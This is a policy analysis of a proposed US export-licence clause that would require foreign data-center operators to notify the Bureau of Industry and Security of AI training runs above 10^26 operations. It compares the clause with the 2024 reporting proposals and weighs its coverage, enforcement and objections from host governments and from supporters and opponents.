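The September proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence. American developers would have notified BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and safety tests, which developers would have had 30 days to answer. BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds.

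Owners of very large clusters would also have had to report, even if they trained nothing. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. The remote-access rule starts at about 758 H100s.

Asking about future plans would have avoided much but not all of the delay in the 2024 data-center reports. Suppose a developer files its notice on 15 January, decides on a new run two weeks later and starts it on 1 February with 100,000 H100s. The run ends around 2 March, about six weeks before the next notice is due on 15 April.

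BIS gave a defence reason for asking about safety in general. It expected manufacturers to build AI models into military equipment, where an unreliable model could cause deaths, so the government needed to know how developers had tested their models. This reasoning is hard to apply to exports, because the US armed forces are unlikely to buy a model that a Brazilian company trained in Abu Dhabi.

The other proposal, issued in January by the Department of Commerce (2024), would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. If a deal could result in a foreign customer training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, the cloud company would also have had to report it within 15 days of the deal or of learning about it. The department planned to set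 the technical threshold later. A cloud company would have had no further duties if a customer and all its owners were American.

The table compares the proposals with the illustrative clause, assuming that every run is above the relevant threshold and that BIS puts the clause in Saffron's licence.

| Training run | September 2024: developer reports | January 2024: cloud company reports | Illustrative clause: operator notifies |
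|---|---|---|---|
| American developer, its own chips in Texas | Yes | No | No |
| American developer, Saffron's chips in Abu Dhabi | Yes | No | Yes |
| French developer, American cloud company's chips in Texas | No | Yes | No |
| French developer, Saffron's chips in Abu Dhabi | No | No | Yes |

Together, the two proposals would have covered nearly all large runs in the United States, but they would have imposed different duties on American and foreign developers. The clause would cover the French run in Abu Dhabi, which both proposals missed, but not the two runs in Texas.

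Neither proposal appears to have taken effect. Both relied on the October 2023 executive order on AI, which Jenner & Block describes as repealed. The cloud proposal also relied on a January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, so the customer checks have a second legal basis. Whether the department has formally withdrawn either proposal is unconfirmed.

### Which data centers need US permission

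The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a condition in a licence only where someone needs a licence. It could reach more data centers by writing the clause as an end-use control, like the remote-access rule, which applies to data centers "wherever located" if they use chips subject to US export rules. BIS would then require a licence for chips that someone knows will be used for a large training run without notice and a plan.

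The table shows where each method would work under the rules of November 2026.

| Data center | Licence needed to receive advanced chips? | Could an end-use control apply? |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | No | No, if the chips never leave the country |
| British-owned, in London | No | Yes |
| Chinese-owned, in Dublin | Yes | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | No, if the parties meet the reporting requirement | Yes |
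| Japanese-owned, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Any owner, in the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes |
| Any owner, in China | Yes | Yes |

The Chinese-owned site in Dublin needs a licence because of its parent company, a requirement restated in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil follow the same pattern as Malaysia. BIS could extend the clause to American-owned sites in these five countries by adding it to the terms of their exemption.

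A data center in any foreign country may also need a licence to rent more than about 758 H100s to Chinese companies. But if BIS put the clause only in those licences, it would mostly regulate operators with Chinese customers, which would defeat the purpose of a neutral rule.

The draft rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would have given a licence condition much wider reach. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the rule would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. BIS's controls over foreign-made advanced chips still apply worldwide, so the agency has some of the legal tools it would need to try again.

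No public register shows where developers train their largest models, so any estimate of the share that a licence condition would miss has to rely on computing capacity. In a 2025 survey of large AI clusters, Epoch AI found about 75 percent of the computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China. Clusters in the United States need no export licence, and a condition on new deliveries would not cover clusters already running in China. The remaining 10 percent or so includes clusters in countries such as Britain and Japan, where most operators need no licence. On these figures, a condition in new licences would miss more than 90 percent of existing capacity. The estimate is rough, because the survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, came before the big Gulf licences and measured capacity rather than training.

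The remaining share could still matter. The publicly announced licences for Microsoft, G42 and Humain in the Gulf cover the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could complete about 25 training runs of 10^26 operations a year. An end-use control would also cover Britain and Japan, but still not the United States, where most of the capacity is. This limited coverage is the weakest part of the argument for the clause.

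### What approval is worth to an operator

Saffron would probably accept the clause if the alternative were to receive no American chips. Suppose it rents out each H100 for $2 an hour, an invented price. A customer that uses 16,000 of them for 183 days to train a model with 10^26 operations pays Saffron about $140 million. Sending BIS a short notice and storing a document costs very little by comparison. The greater risk for Saffron is that the customer rents chips in Texas instead, where the clause doesn't apply.

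Saffron could also buy Chinese chips. In April 2025, seven Republican senators warned the Commerce Secretary that the AI Diffusion Rule would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. But according to Morgan Lewis, BIS warned in May 2025 guidance that certain advanced Chinese chips probably needed a US licence when they were designed and made. Anyone who uses such chips without authorization could face fines or prison under General Prohibition 10, a broad ban on dealing with goods involved in an export violation.

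The senators' warning also applies less to this clause than to the rule they were attacking, which rationed the chips themselves. Saffron could have as many chips as its licences allowed, and in practice the clause would affect only customers with very large training runs. SIA (2025), the American chip makers' association, complained that the AI Diffusion Rule imposed controls "regardless of use case or cluster size" and covered consumer products as well as data centers. This clause avoids that complaint because it depends on the type and amount of computing, though the association might well object to it for other reasons.

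Under the January 2025 standards, BIS could have punished a breach by revoking approval in one country or worldwide, or by refusing further licences. For operators that already have all the chips they need, General Prohibition 10 could be a stronger threat. If breaking the clause counted as a violation of the export rules, anyone who knew about the violation would risk breaking the law by repairing, financing or buying the chips involved. Saffron's maintenance company and its bank would have reason to insist that it comply.

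BIS would have to use the same clause in every kind of approval. If the clause bound only validated end users, Saffron's suppliers could avoid it by applying for individual licences. Conditions may also lapse when BIS lifts the underlying control on a chip or country. An end-use control would last longer, because BIS can restrict particular uses of goods that otherwise need no licence.

### Host governments and customers

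The Emirati government might reasonably ask why a data center in Abu Dhabi should report to Washington about an Emirati company's research. A research center at Fudan University in Shanghai raises a similar objection to chip-tracking proposals, warning that if BIS made location tracking a condition of access, even servers at research institutions in Europe and Asia could be "within the traceable reach of the U.S. regulatory system."

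This objection applies to a neutral clause too, and in one way it is stronger. The clause would cover the Emirates' own leading AI companies, which a rule about Chinese customers would not. Some governments might find it easier to turn away a few foreign customers than to let Washington monitor their national champions. BIS could soften the objection by sending the host government a copy of each notice, or by letting a local auditor check the safety plans.

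Customers may also fear that their notices will end up with American intelligence agencies. The January 2025 standards gave them some reason to worry by requiring operators to send their chip inventories to "BIS and other agencies". Confidentiality rules in US export law keep such information from competitors and the public, but they don't prevent government agencies from sharing it with each other. The clause reduces the risk by leaving the plan with the operator, though the notice would still reveal who was about to train a very large model and when.

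The neutral clause is clearly better for privacy. The January 2024 proposal would have required the cloud companies it covered to collect owners' names and addresses, payment details and internet addresses to find out who ultimately owned a foreign customer. A notice under the clause needs only a company's name and a few facts about its training run. Collecting personal data from people in the European Union for BIS could conflict with the EU's data protection law, under which a foreign authority's demand does not by itself justify handing over such data.

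The clause would also cause fewer problems under laws against discrimination. In 2021, China passed a law that lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out a foreign country's "discriminatory" restrictions against them. If Saffron refuses a Chinese company because of the remote-access rule, it could face such a lawsuit. A Chinese company would find it much harder to call the clause discriminatory, since American and Dutch customers have to submit the same plan. Saffron could still face legal trouble for refusing a Chinese customer that would not submit a plan.

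Contract wording can also be a problem because, according to Morgan Lewis, customers in China may not be able to acknowledge that US export controls apply to them. The firm suggests that each side promise to share accurate information that the other needs to meet its legal duties, without endorsing any country's law. Saffron could ask all its customers for safety plans on those terms.

A neutral clause would therefore probably be easier for operators to administer, and for governments to defend in public, than a nationality test. The largest American and European developers would like it less, because a test for Chinese ownership doesn't affect them.

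### The same run in Texas

The illustrative clause passes the earlier neutrality test because its duties don't change if a Brazilian company replaces a Japanese one in Saffron's data center and everything else stays the same.

But the test keeps the data center in the same place. In principle, Brazilian, Japanese and American developers could avoid the duties equally easily by renting chips in Texas instead of Abu Dhabi. The clause treats developers equally but puts foreign data-center operators at a disadvantage. If developers wanted to avoid the paperwork, they would move large training runs to the United States, which some American officials might welcome but which would do nothing for safety.

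Even a neutrally worded rule would also burden developers of some nationalities somewhat more than others. An American company is more likely to have its own data center in the United States, and an Emirati company may have promised its government to train at home.

A matching US law would fix most of this. Congress could require the same notice and the same kind of plan for every run above 10^26 operations in the United States, including a company's runs on its own chips. The duties would have to match closely, because the difference would remain if American developers filed a single page each year while Saffron's customers wrote a full plan for every run.

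Some inequality would remain even then. A developer in Texas accused of breaking the law could defend itself in court, while Saffron could lose its chip supply through a decision that is very hard to challenge. American voters could also change the law in Texas, but Emiratis would have no say over the clause in Abu Dhabi. An agreement between the two governments, with the same penalties in both places, would be fairer than two matching American rules.

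BIS could write this principle into the clause by having the clause take effect only once an equivalent duty applied in the United States. BIS made a similar promise about inference in January 2025. Congress might never impose that duty, but if Epoch AI's figures are roughly right, a law covering the United States would reach many times more computing power than the clause on its own. The clause makes more sense as an extension of such a law than as a substitute for it.

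### Supporters and opponents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the September 2024 proposal. It called reports on large training runs "a promising first step" towards protecting the public from dangerous capabilities. Heim and colleagues had argued earlier that year that cloud companies' duties should cover both domestic and foreign developers. Neither has endorsed this clause, but both give its supporters their best argument. A government can't respond to a dangerous model it doesn't know about, and requiring one short notice would let it learn about all of them without first deciding which countries to trust.

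The Trump administration takes a different view of what export controls are for. Jenner & Block quote the head of BIS, Under Secretary Kessler, who wants to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. When the Biden administration created the Data Center VEU, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* also described the companies that would receive the chips as "trusted end users". In the Trump administration's view, once the United States trusts a buyer, further supervision mainly helps Chinese competitors. BIS dismissed the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

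The clause is much simpler than that rule, so the objection about complexity is weaker here. A stronger argument from the same side is that BIS has limited influence over foreign operators and should use it to prevent diversion to China. Saffron might agree to report on Chinese customers or on large training runs, but resist doing both. Saffron would also have to make more judgments it is badly placed to make. Data centers "are not the police", Morgan Lewis writes, and many of their decisions about customers will inevitably be wrong. That is a good reason to limit the operator's job to counting chips and storing a document, and to leave the assessment of safety plans to someone else.

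The November 2026 rule contains no similar clause. BIS presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Supporters have until the public comment period ends to propose a version that covers every customer.
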